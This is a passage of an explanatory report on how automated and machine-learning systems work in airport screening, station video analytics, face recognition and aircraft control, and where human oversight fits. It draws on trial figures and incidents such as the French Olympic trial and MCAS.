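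### American lanes without a document check

The United States is moving part of its checkpoint towards the same arrangement. TSA's PreCheck programme gives lighter screening to travellers who have passed a background check. Some members can now use Touchless ID, which replaces the document shown at the podium with a one-to-many face search. TSA says a camera takes the passenger's picture, and a service run by US Customs and Border Protection compares it with a gallery of photographs that passengers have already given the government, for example for a passport or visa.

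TSA's Touchless ID programme has grown quickly. FOX 32 Chicago's *TSA adding Touchless ID to speed up airport security lines* (2026) reported in March that TSA planned to reach 65 airports by spring, and travel writer Bob Vidra's *TSA Touchless ID Lands at 65 US Airports* reported that it had done so by June. Houston Airports' *TSA PreCheck Touchless ID now at IAH, HOU* (2026) announced dedicated lanes at both of the city's main airports in April. Users must be PreCheck members, upload a valid passport to an airline profile and fly with a participating airline. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted five such airlines in January. These travellers have good photographs on file and want to be recognised, so a high success rate among them would not predict the rate for other passengers.

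A passenger who matches continues by default to physical screening without showing an identity document. An officer at the lane may see the result but would have to ask for a document to check it, whereas a doubtful officer at the CAT-2 podium can compare the face with the licence. A false match would also have a different effect here, because the system would treat the passenger as another person in the gallery and retrieve that person's flight and screening status. Passengers who don't match go through the ordinary check, which is why TSA still tells everyone to carry a physical ID.

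In August 2025, TSA began a pilot of automated gates with CLEAR, a company that sells faster identity checks to paying members. The gate compares the member's face with an identity document and a boarding pass, and if the check succeeds, the member goes straight to physical screening. CLEAR says this takes three to six seconds, according to Biometric Update. A summary of Nextgov's *TSA, CLEAR rolling out biometric eGates at 3 U.S. airports* lists Atlanta as the first site, with Washington's Reagan National and Seattle-Tacoma due to follow the same month, and describes the pilot as a step before wider deployment.

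TSA says that it remains in control at every step and that the gate automates its vetting authority without replacing it. Nextgov's account partly supports this. CLEAR sends TSA limited data, has no access to watchlists, can't override TSA's decision about the gate and doesn't open gates by hand. The authority therefore stays with the government, not the company, but a government computer can exercise it just as an officer can. When a member passes, the gate opens by default and nobody needs to inspect a document. It stays closed to a member who fails, and officers have to sort out the problem, as at a border e-gate.

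A mistake at these gates has more limited consequences than one at the border, where a person let through by mistake is already in the country. Everyone who passes these gates must still go through the bag and body scanners, so an impostor would reach the departure gate under a false name but not with an unscreened bag.

### Body scanners: the machine says where to search

Most body scanners at airports use millimetre waves, which are radio waves that pass through clothing but bounce off skin and most hidden objects. Antennas send the waves from several directions and record the reflections, which software uses to reconstruct the surface of the body. A second program, usually called automated target recognition, searches that surface for shapes unusual for a body, such as a flat, hard-edged patch at the hip, and marks their location with a box on a human outline that is the same for every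 passenger. The officer sees only the marked outline, not the image of the passenger's body.

With the first US body scanners, an officer in a separate room studied a detailed image of each passenger's body and radioed the result to a colleague at the scanner. Many passengers hated this, and in 2012 Congress required TSA to fit its scanners with software that produced a generic outline instead. By the middle of 2013 the agency had removed the machines that couldn't produce one. Officers stopped viewing the detailed images because of privacy concerns, not because of a breakthrough in AI.

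If the software finds nothing, the screen shows a clear result and the officer waves the passenger through, unless something else has prompted a search. The officer has no image to assess, so the software's result in effect determines that there is no search. If the software marks an area, an officer must pat it down before the passenger can leave. The software determines where the officer searches, and the officer decides whether anything found there is a threat. Very few passengers carry weapons, so most marks presumably come from something harmless, such as a tissue, a thick seam or sweat.

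As with alarm-only viewing of bags, the officer can't catch what the machine misses. A targeted search also depends on the machine marking the right place.

Some products and versions of the recognition software contain a learned model, but outsiders can seldom tell which. A 2017 contest is good evidence that the US government wanted one. The Department of Homeland Security offered $1.5 million in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, for algorithms that could estimate the chance of a hidden object in each of 17 zones of a scanned body. The contest shows that machine learning suits the task, but not which scanners now use it.

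### Self-service screening in Las Vegas

In March 2024 TSA began testing a checkpoint in Las Vegas where passengers screen themselves. A video monitor gives step-by-step instructions, and exit doors open automatically for a passenger who has completed the steps and is cleared by the system, Air Transport World reported. A passenger who isn't cleared stays behind closed doors until they have removed the forgotten phone or belt and tried again, or until an officer steps in.

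The trial was less autonomous than "self-service" suggests. Fortune (2024) reported that TSA officers would still check identity documents and carry out any pat-downs, and that the system would take up two lanes, at first only between 5.30am and 1.30pm. TSA (2024) said that the screening standards would be the same as in ordinary PreCheck lanes and that the test was reserved for PreCheck passengers, although Fortune reported that some others might be sent there too. These accounts date from the launch, so they describe how TSA meant the prototype to work and do not cover missed weapons or false alarms. The main change they describe is in who gives instructions and who opens the door. In an ordinary lane, the body scanner already determines whether most passengers need a search, and an officer waves through those who don't. In Las Vegas, a motorised door let them through instead.

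### Watchlists, rules and risk scores

A government computer has usually assessed passengers before they reach any of these machines. Descriptions of "AI risk scoring" at airports tend to mix up three techniques.

In the simplest system, TSA's Secure Flight programme, airlines send each passenger's name, date of birth and sex to the agency, which compares them with government watchlists. The airline can't issue a boarding pass until it receives the result. A passenger with no match gets an ordinary boarding pass, one on the list for extra screening gets a pass marked so that checkpoint staff carry it out, and one on the No Fly List gets none. Matching names with different spellings takes fairly sophisticated software, but officials decide who is on the lists. The government makes the basic procedure public but keeps the names secret.

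Rules can also pick out people whom no agency has named. An analyst might write a rule that flags anyone who took a certain route, paid in a certain way and stayed for less than a certain time. TSA's Quiet Skies programme, which the Department of Homeland Security ended in June 2025, used rules based on travel patterns and intelligence to select passengers for extra screening and sometimes for observation by air marshals. This report counts such rules as conventional automation because a person wrote them and could explain them, even though software applies them to millions of passengers. The public knows that such rules exist but not what they contain.

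A learned model would instead be trained on past cases to find which combinations of details predict trouble. Much less is public about whether any government scores airline passengers this way, and EU law restricts it. A 2016 EU directive lets authorities compare airline booking records with databases and with criteria set in advance. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review, partly because a person flagged by an opaque model might be unable to challenge the result. The ruling leaves some room for argument about whether this also excludes a model that developers train once and then freeze, since it would no longer change itself but would still be opaque.

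Under the directive, a passenger whom the system doesn't flag travels as usual. If the system flags someone, an official must review the case individually before the authorities act. The authorities may not take a decision that seriously affects a person based on automated processing alone. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison turned out, on review, to be false positives.

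## Cameras that raise alerts about people and objects

Security cameras far outnumber the people available to watch them. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a French trial. Video analytics software searches the live images for particular events and shows an operator which camera to look at.

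### From video frames to an alert

A video is a series of still images, called frames, often 25 a second. The first step is object detection, in which a neural network takes one frame and produces a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "person" or "suitcase" and a confidence score. Developers train the network on images in which people have drawn and labelled the rectangles. In a simple system the network treats every frame separately, so its output doesn't link the person in one frame to the same person in the next.

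The second step, tracking, makes that link. A basic method measures how much two rectangles overlap. If $A$ is a rectangle in one frame and $B$ a rectangle in the next, the overlap is

$$\frac{\text{area of } A\cap B}{\text{area of } A\cup B}$$

The tracker divides the area the two rectangles share by the total area they cover together. People barely move in a twenty-fifth of a second, so the result is close to 1 when both rectangles show the same person, and the tracker gives them the same identity number. If somebody else walks in front of the camera, the tracker may lose the person and then assign them a new number, which restarts any timer attached to the old one.

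The third step is usually a rule that a person has set. For "person on the tracks", someone draws an outline around the tracks on the camera's image, and the software raises an alert when the bottom edge of a "person" rectangle falls inside it. For "bag left for five minutes", the rule might be that a bag's rectangle has stayed still for five minutes with no person within a chosen distance. These rules define trespassing and abandonment in terms of the people and bags that the learned model recognises. When a rule is met, the software sends the operator a notice with the camera, the time and the type of event.

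Some events, such as falls, are hard to define with a rule. Developers may instead train a model to recognize a fall directly from short clips of people falling.

A rule can produce the wrong result even when the model has recognised everything correctly. A camera image is flat, so the head and chest of someone standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the tracks. A suitcase looks abandoned if its owner is standing just outside the picture. The software can also miss a suitcase that really is abandoned if a stranger stops next to it, because it can't tell the stranger from the owner. The Comité d'évaluation found all three problems in the French trial.

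### The French trial

The French law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed an experiment in which software analysed live camera images at large sports, recreational and cultural events. It ruled out face recognition and any other use of biometric data. The Paris police, SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part. Between April and December 2024 they used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places, with about 800 cameras. The company Wintics supplied almost all of the software, and Videtics supplied Cannes.

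The software could look for eight things: people or vehicles in forbidden zones, movement in the wrong direction, dense crowds, sudden crowd movements, abandoned objects, visible firearms, fires and people on the ground after a fall. The developers had frozen the models beforehand. Before each event, staff drew the detection zones and set the thresholds. A typical threshold for a dense crowd was more than ten people, at a density above five per square metre.

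The software was purely advisory. At RATP, operators in a separate room checked each alert first and passed it to the security control room only if it seemed to need attention. The control room then decided whether to send anyone. Alerts named the event but did not mark the part of the image that had triggered them, so the operators had to find it themselves. RATP would have liked a marker, whereas SNCF preferred its operators to judge the image without being influenced by the software.

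The operators' counts show large differences between types of event:

| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | Technically correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Forbidden zone | 1,546 | 79% |
| RATP, Olympics | Dense crowd | 346 | 88% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 22% |
| SNCF, six events | Forbidden zone | 893 | 74% |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 33% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Dense crowd | 401 | 90% |

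At both rail operators, intrusion alerts were fairly reliable, but most alerts about abandoned objects were false. During the Olympics, 168 of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts were false. The software mistook station furniture for luggage in 94 of them, and a puddle, a reflection or the light caused 35. It also sometimes classed people sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 concerned cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered only 21 relevant.

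The Comité d'évaluation reports that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts overall during the Olympics were correct, but this doesn't fit the committee's other figures. Even if all 660 correct intrusion alerts from the six events had come during the Olympics, the correct share would be at most 78%.

The settings also partly explain the low number of false alerts about crowds. RATP set the speed threshold for a "crowd movement" so high that the software raised no such alert during the Olympics. The software detected fires and falls poorly at any setting. It mistook car headlights, illuminated signs and sunlight on fountains for fires, and in Cannes it mistook a pavement for a person on the ground.

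Cannes had the worst start, with 17 cameras producing 37,194 alerts during the 13 days of its film festival. That was about one every 30 seconds, day and night, for the single police officer on each shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none of those required an on-site check. The city later raised the alert thresholds and chose cameras closer to the ground, which reduced the false alerts. Across all its events, Cannes sent officers to check only one alert, and the object turned out to be a blunt sword won at a fairground stall.

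### How many alerts were worth having

RATP's figures for the Olympics are complete enough to work out the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, directly from the counts. The software raised 2,085 alerts about intrusions, crowds and abandoned objects, of which 1,569 were technically correct:

$$\frac{1{,}569}{2{,}085} = 75\%$$

But the operators passed on only 14 of them to the security control room:

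$$\frac{14}{2{,}085} = 0.7\%$$

Both figures are right. The 75% includes every technically correct alert, while the figure of about one in 150 includes only alerts that someone needs to act on. For example, an alert about a maintenance worker on the tracks is correct, because the worker is in a forbidden zone, but no one needs to respond to it. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 75%, even though very few of the alerts would be useful to the person at the screen.

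Technical mistakes were rare on each camera. RATP analysed up to 300 video streams at a time for 20 days, which is at most 6,000 camera-days, and counted 516 false alerts, or about one per camera every 12 days. But if all of RATP's roughly 14,000 cameras raised alerts at the trial's rate, operators would receive about 4,900 alerts a day, of which about 33 would be worth passing on. The real figures would differ, because RATP picked cameras to suit the Olympic programme and the Games filled its stations with security staff.

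The number of useful alerts was low partly because those staff often dealt with problems before an alert could help. SNCF credits the software with three interventions during the Olympics, all for intrusions, and one during the Paralympics, when staff at the Gare du Nord sealed off an area and brought in a dog team because of an abandoned object.

This calculation leaves out the detection rate, which can't be measured without finding the events that the software failed to flag. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked operators to check samples of footage, and wanted them to stage intrusions and leave bags in stations, but they rarely did such checks. SNCF compared the alerts with its incident reports and found no missed events of the relevant types on the cameras in use. This is mildly encouraging, but the comparison would not reveal an event that nobody had reported.

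The committee concluded that the software's operational value was limited but real. Parliament has since twice extended the trial, which was due to end in March 2025. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* describes a first extension to the end of 2027 and a government request for a second, to the end of 2030. The second became law on 18 August 2026, as Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026) reports, and the law also allows the software in some buildings open to the public that are particularly exposed to threats. The Constitutional Council approved nearly all of the law, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), but it limited each authorisation for permanently threatened sites to three months, which the authorities can renew.

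The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, told senators that the software only assists human operators who have too many screens to watch. The trial supports that description, but it gives less support to his view that the software is indispensable. In Public Sénat's *« L'IA, j'y crois beaucoup »*, the head of the Paris police, Patrice Faure, argued for wider use but conceded that the results at the Games had been mixed.

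### Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) had already tried similar software on a smaller scale. From October 2022 to September 2023, the software analysed images from existing cameras at Willesden Green, a suburban Underground station with many passengers and few staff. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* describes a system that sent alerts to the station supervisor's computer or tablet. The supervisor marked each alert as valid and needing action, valid but needing none, or invalid.

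Many of the rules were time limits. The software raised an alert if someone sat on a bench for more than ten minutes, stood over the platform's yellow line for more than 30 seconds or loitered in the ticket hall for more than 15 minutes. TfL set some of these limits to match how people had behaved before earlier suicide attempts on the network. The model only had to find a person, and TfL's specialists supplied the assumption that ten minutes on a bench might be a warning sign.

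| Alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| Access to closed platforms and platform ends | over 7,000 |
| Standing over the yellow line | 2,194 |
| Sitting on a bench for a long time | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters | 644 |
| Passengers stuck at the gates or stairs | 127 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Wheelchairs | 59 |
| Weapons | 6 |

These counts include rehearsals, in which staff acted out the events to train and test the models. TfL knew of no real weapons incident during the trial, so the six weapons alerts presumably came from sessions in which a police firearms officer carried a handgun and a machete through the closed station. TfL had originally planned to detect aggression, but it could not get the training data it needed and used "raised arms" instead.

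Some errors occurred because the model could not tell a folding bicycle from an ordinary one or an e-scooter from a child's scooter, and TfL eventually turned those alerts off. Other errors came from how the alerts were defined. The fare evasion alerts included "tailgating", in which two people pass through a gate together, so they flagged children walking close behind their parents. TfL fixed this by having the system ignore anyone shorter than the gate, which presumably means it also misses short adults and teenagers who duck.

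As at RATP, many accurate alerts were of no use to staff, and TfL also switched some of these off. The litter detector annoyed staff by reporting newspapers and paper cups. At one platform end, the software reported the driver every time a train terminated there, so TfL removed that gate from the system.

The system raised over 44,000 alerts, and about 25,000 closed without anyone looking at them. Most of these must have concerned fare evasion, which TfL recorded without alerting station staff because it feared that confrontations could turn violent. Supervisors received the other 19,000 or so, about 55 a day. TfL says staff acknowledged over 60% of these alerts, but only 36% of those about people who might be at risk on the platform. Using the system was voluntary, and responses declined in the later months.

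Some supervisors answered alerts hours or even days late, which raised the average response time, so TfL made the system close any alert that nobody had answered within an hour. TfL says, correctly, that the software "does not make decisions for staff". But if a supervisor was busy elsewhere for that hour, an alert about a person in distress on a bench would be recorded as closed without anyone having decided whether to help.

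### Fences, riverbanks and borders

Intrusion alerts are more useful in areas where nobody should be. During the Games, the Paris police put cameras on poles at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne to watch a large uninhabited area across the river, where they had no permanent patrols. Branches moving in the wind, animals and insects set off many false alerts. But police could check an alert with a drone and had bicycle patrols close enough to respond. The Comité d'évaluation credits the police's use of the software with only one intervention, which took place at this site. A visit to the site also provided one of the few checks on whether the software missed people. It had detected two police patrols in the zone, and records confirmed that no other patrols had entered that day.

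The Paris police found cameras a useful addition to ordinary intrusion sensors at the Porte de Versailles exhibition centre, because officers could see what had set off an alarm before sending anyone. The software worked much worse in poor light, and most railway intrusions happen at night.

On the US border with Mexico, Customs and Border Protection uses surveillance towers that automate more of the process. When a tower's radar detects movement, the tower turns its camera towards it, and a learned model labels the object as, for example, a person, an animal or a vehicle. Border Patrol agents then decide whether to go there. The tower therefore controls its own camera but only advises on the response, which is the step that affects people.

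There is less public evidence about airport fences and electricity substations, and much of it comes from companies that sell the equipment. Missed intrusions tend to become public by accident. In August 2012 a man whose jet ski had broken down swam ashore at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport, which had a perimeter detection system that cost about $100 million. He climbed the fence and crossed runways before an airline worker noticed him.

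### Looking for faces on a watchlist

Live face recognition uses cameras to find particular people rather than particular events. Police prepare a watchlist of photographs and set up cameras in a busy place. The software compares each passing face with the watchlist and sends any match to officers nearby. An officer compares the live image with the watchlist photograph and decides whether to approach the person.

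British Transport Police began a six-month facial recognition pilot at London Bridge station on 11 February 2026. City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* reports that an officer reviews each alert before deciding whether to intervene. The headline is misleading, because the children in the article triggered fare evasion alerts at stations including Willesden Green, where the software did not use face recognition.

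The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, publishes more detailed figures. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned over 3 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which the force counted ten as false. Officers made 962 arrests as a result of the deployments. By the force's count, about 99.5% of the alerts were correct. Most alarms about rare things are false, but here false alerts were much rarer than correct ones, at about one per 300,000 faces compared with about one per 1,500. Wanted people on a busy London street are also much more common than bombs in luggage.

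These figures come from the police themselves and don't show how many people on the watchlist passed unnoticed. In a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory, the Metropolitan Police's software recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist at one setting. Eight of the ten false alerts in the police figures concerned Black people. Ten alerts are too few to give a reliable rate, but the imbalance is a good reason for further testing.

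A wrong alert can also influence what officers do after they stop someone. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a false match. He said they held him for almost half an hour and asked for his fingerprints even though he had shown them identity documents. If his account is right, the officers gave the match more weight than the documents.

### The snack packet in Baltimore County

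Firearms are among the hardest things for video analytics to detect, because a gun is small in the image and people hold many other things in a similar way. In Cannes, the software raised false alarms about outstretched arms, bag straps, pushchairs and a person scratching their nose. Wintics chose not to offer gun detection in the French trial because it did not consider its software good enough.

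On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old pupil was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating crisps. The school system used software from the company Omnilert to search images from its existing security cameras for guns, and the software flagged the packet in his hands as a possible firearm.

At least two groups of people then reviewed the image. Omnilert said that its own review team confirmed that the image appeared to show a firearm and passed it to the school system's safety team within seconds. The safety team found no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the school's principal did not realise it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local police station. Several police cars arrived. Officers pointed guns at the pupil, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him,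 but found no weapon.

Omnilert acknowledged that the object was not a gun but said the process had worked as intended, because its purpose was rapid human verification. The school system's superintendent also said the program had done what it was supposed to do. They were right in the narrow sense that the software could not send police anywhere and a person did correct its mistake. But the first reviewers had confirmed the false alert, and the correction did not reach the principal in time.

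The system was advisory, since every step after the alert depended on a person. But once the principal reported the alert, police would come unless somebody called them off, and the people who knew the alert was false were not part of that conversation. RATP's arrangement carried less of this risk because alerts went only to its checking room, where operators passed a few on to the security control room.

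Information was also lost as the alert was passed on. The model had given a score to a shape in an image. The reviewers received this as a possible gun, and the police received it as a report of a gun. The county police said that their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had at the time. Officers responding to a report of a gun at a school have little reason to suspect a crisp packet unless the caller tells them that the report came from software and that someone has already cancelled it.

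## What flies an aircraft, and where machine learning is on board

Software moves the control surfaces for most of an airline flight, but engineers specified its behaviour in advance. The camera systems in the last section, by contrast, contain learned models and leave the response to people. Learned models have also steered full-size aircraft, mainly on test flights with a pilot ready to take over.

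### Automation without learning

An autopilot is a closed-loop controller. To hold an altitude, it compares the measured altitude with the set point that the pilots have selected, moves the elevators (hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down) and measures again, many times a second. In a textbook version, the elevator command $u$ depends on the altitude error $e$:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

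The first term responds to the current error, the second to an error that has persisted, and the third to how quickly the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants and vary them with airspeed on a fixed schedule, because the same elevator movement has a larger effect at high speed. A real autopilot links several such controllers, but all of its behaviour comes from equations that people wrote and tested. Pilots supervise the autopilot. By default the aircraft keeps following their last selections, and they can disconnect the autopilot with a button.

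In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. This lets engineers build in limits. In normal operation, an Airbus A320 won't bank beyond 67 degrees, however long the pilot holds the stick to one side. On a Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near the limit, but a pilot can exceed it by pushing harder. Conventional software on Airbus airliners has been able to overrule pilots since the A320 entered service in 1988.

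Automatic landing is older still. A British Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers in 1965. To land automatically, an aircraft follows two radio beams from the ground, one for direction and one for the angle of descent. Near the runway, the computer uses height readings from a downward-pointing radio altimeter to determine when to raise the nose. According to Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*, a Boeing 777 needs the ground equipment, two qualified pilots, and duplicate autopilots and receivers to land this way. The pilots watch throughout and can abandon the landing.

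### MCAS

Software that used no machine learning contributed to two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX by moving a control surface against the pilots' wishes.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. When the nose points steeply upwards relative to the airflow, the engine casings add lift ahead of the wing, which makes it easier to raise the nose further. Regulators require aircraft to be designed so that pilots have to pull harder as they approach a stall, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

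MCAS followed a simple rule. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed a threshold, it moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but if the angle still read too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

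On 29 October 2018, that sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading led to an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crash that killed 157 people. The Ethiopian crew had switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as Boeing's procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

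On both flights the software did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was wrong. Boeing had let a single sensor trigger large movements of a control surface, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within seconds. MCAS was nominally supervised, since a crew could stop it, but Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the Lion Air pilots didn't know it existed. The redesign, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved in November 2020, is also conventional. It compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column.

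### Collision avoidance from a table

Airliners carry a unit that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. The established version, TCAS II, follows rules that engineers wrote and amended over many years. Its successor, the ACAS X family, works differently enough that some people call it AI. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led its development for the FAA, with separate versions for airliners, large drones and small drones. Standards bodies published the standard for the airliner version in 2018.

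The engineers first divide the possible encounters into a very large number of states. Each state combines the height difference, both aircraft's climb rates, the time until they are closest and the instruction already in force. They then write a probability model of how the two aircraft might move in the next second, and assign costs: a very high one for a near collision, small ones for issuing an alert or reversing an earlier instruction. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculates the expected cost of every possible instruction $a$ in every state $s$:

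$$J(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} J(s',a')$$

$C$ is the immediate cost. The sum adds up the future cost from each possible next state $s'$, weighted by that state's probability, assuming the system chooses the lowest-cost instruction from there on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system assigns a penalty of 1 to a collision and 0.01 to an alert. If the risk of collision is 2% without an alert and 0.1% with an instruction to climb, the expected penalty is 0.02 for staying silent and 0.011 (0.001 plus 0.01) for alerting, so the system issues the alert. If the aircraft are further apart and the risks are 0.5% and 0.05%, the expected penalties are 0.005 and 0.0105, so the system stays silent. Engineers can reduce needless alerts by raising the penalty for an alert, but the system will then also alert later in real emergencies.

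All this happens years before the flight, and the unit on the aircraft looks up the results in stored tables. Because its sensors are imprecise, it estimates how likely each possible state of the encounter is, weights the stored scores by those probabilities, and picks the instruction with the best average score.

In this report's terms, ACAS X is conventional automation, because its behaviour follows from a model and penalties that engineers specified. An inspector can recalculate any entry in its lookup table. A trained network instead produces every output from the same weights, so retraining it to correct one answer can change others.

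The two methods can also be combined. The tables for the large-drone version took up about two gigabytes, and researchers at Stanford University trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce them in a few megabytes. The networks only approximate the tables, so they may give different advice in some states. The researchers therefore developed a way to prove statements about every input within a range, for example that a network will always issue an alert when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. They proved several such properties and found a counterexample to another. Each network had only five inputs, and such proofs are far harder for images from a cockpit camera, which can have millions.

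ACAS X normally advises the pilot, but pilots are supposed to follow it even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board, after one crew followed the controller's instruction to descend instead of their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. When the autopilot is on, some Airbus models can fly the same avoidance manoeuvre automatically unless the pilot intervenes.

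### An emergency landing without the pilot

Garmin's Autoland, for small aircraft, comes closest to the popular idea of a plane that flies itself. Any passenger can start it by pressing a button. It can also start automatically if the pilot doesn't respond after erratic flying or an emergency descent, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*. The system announces the emergency by radio and gives controllers 25 seconds to move other traffic. It then flies to an airport, lowers the landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

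Garmin's system seems to choose the airport using conventional automation, based on published accounts. Garmin's engineers told Plane & Pilot that it uses decision trees and weighted factors. The factors include fuel, runway length, weather and terrain, according to Twin & Turbine, which also reports that Garmin's test pilots vetted the weights. The software ranks the airports and picks one in less than a second. The aircraft can land without radio beams from the ground, but the airport must have a published satellite-guided approach.

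Autoland has limits that a human pilot wouldn't have. The FAA warns that it doesn't avoid other aircraft, follow instructions from controllers or check notices about closed runways. If it loses the satellite signal, it keeps flying straight and doesn't attempt to land until the signal returns.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland had its first real use on 20 December 2025. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely.

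Both pilots were conscious. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they left the system on because of cloud, ice, mountains and an unexplained fault, and were ready to take over. Two qualified pilots were therefore supervising a system intended to fly with nobody at the controls. The operator did not explain why Autoland engaged despite the check for a pilot's response that the FAA describes.

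Meanwhile the software automatically radioed "pilot incapacitation". It couldn't detect that the pilots were well and had chosen to let it continue. Controllers, who couldn't rely on reaching the crew, closed the airport to other traffic. ABC News initially repeated the report of incapacitation in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) and later corrected it.

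Garmin had installed Autoland on more than 1,700 aircraft by then, and on more than 2,500 by October 2026, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026). Daleo (2026) reported in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that the Colorado landing was still the only recorded real-world activation. One success in one attempt is weak statistical evidence, because a system that failed 19 times in 20 would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to come from certification and testing. Twin & Turbine reports that Garmin had completed 800 flights in one aircraft type by the spring of 2019.

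### Why learned software is hard to approve

For ordinary airborne software, developers start with what the aircraft must do and break it down into requirements for each system, then for each piece of software. They must trace every line of code to a requirement and test every requirement. For the most critical software, the tests must also exercise every decision in the code. Engineers draw this process as a V, with requirements descending on the left and tests ascending on the right.

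These checks reveal little about a neural network. Its code mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, so a programmer can easily trace and test it, and a single test image may run nearly every line. But whether the network recognises a runway in low sun depends on perhaps millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. EASA likewise says that requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, which depends heavily on the training data.

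Testing alone can't fill the gap. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs about $3/p$ trials without a failure. Regulators want catastrophic failures of a large airliner's systems to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. Consecutive camera frames are also so similar that a million of them count as far fewer than a million independent trials.

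Conventional systems meet that target by combining careful development with backups that fail independently, because they can't meet it by testing either. This approach also offers a way to use a learned model. For example, a learned vision system might work out an aircraft's position while a conventional monitor compares the answer with satellite navigation and rejects it if the two disagree. The vision system still has to be good, but the aircraft's safety doesn't depend on it alone.

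MCAS also shows that the conventional method, tracing code to requirements, can establish that software does what its designers specified, but not that they specified the right thing.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's answer is a process it calls learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) reported that it changes the V into a W by adding steps for data and training. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the main steps would be:

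1. Developers define the conditions in which the network must work, such as runway widths, approach angles, daylight and visibility.
2. They collect and label images that cover those conditions, look for gaps, such as too few wet runways, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. They choose a type of network, train it and record how they did so.
4. They test the trained network on images it has never processed, and check that small changes such as glare or a dirty lens don't upset it.
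5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, often with less precise numbers, and test it again because the conversion can change its output.
6. They test the whole system against the original requirements, and someone independent checks the data and the training.

Developers can show that their images cover every condition they have listed, but not that they have listed every condition that matters. According to EASA, aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards AI that reasons from explicitly written knowledge.

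Applicants first faced these demands case by case. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for technology that the existing rules don't cover. It followed proposals in recent certification projects to include a deep neural network. It requires an applicant to meet every relevant objective in EASA's guidance of the time, but it doesn't approve any product.

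EASA published the first general proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with a three-month consultation. It sets out specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers models that learn from data, in systems that assist people or work with them. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would initially limit how critical such a system could be. Models would still have to stay frozen in service, but developers could retrain them on the ground and install the result as a controlled update. AIN (2025) quotes EASA's aim of "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

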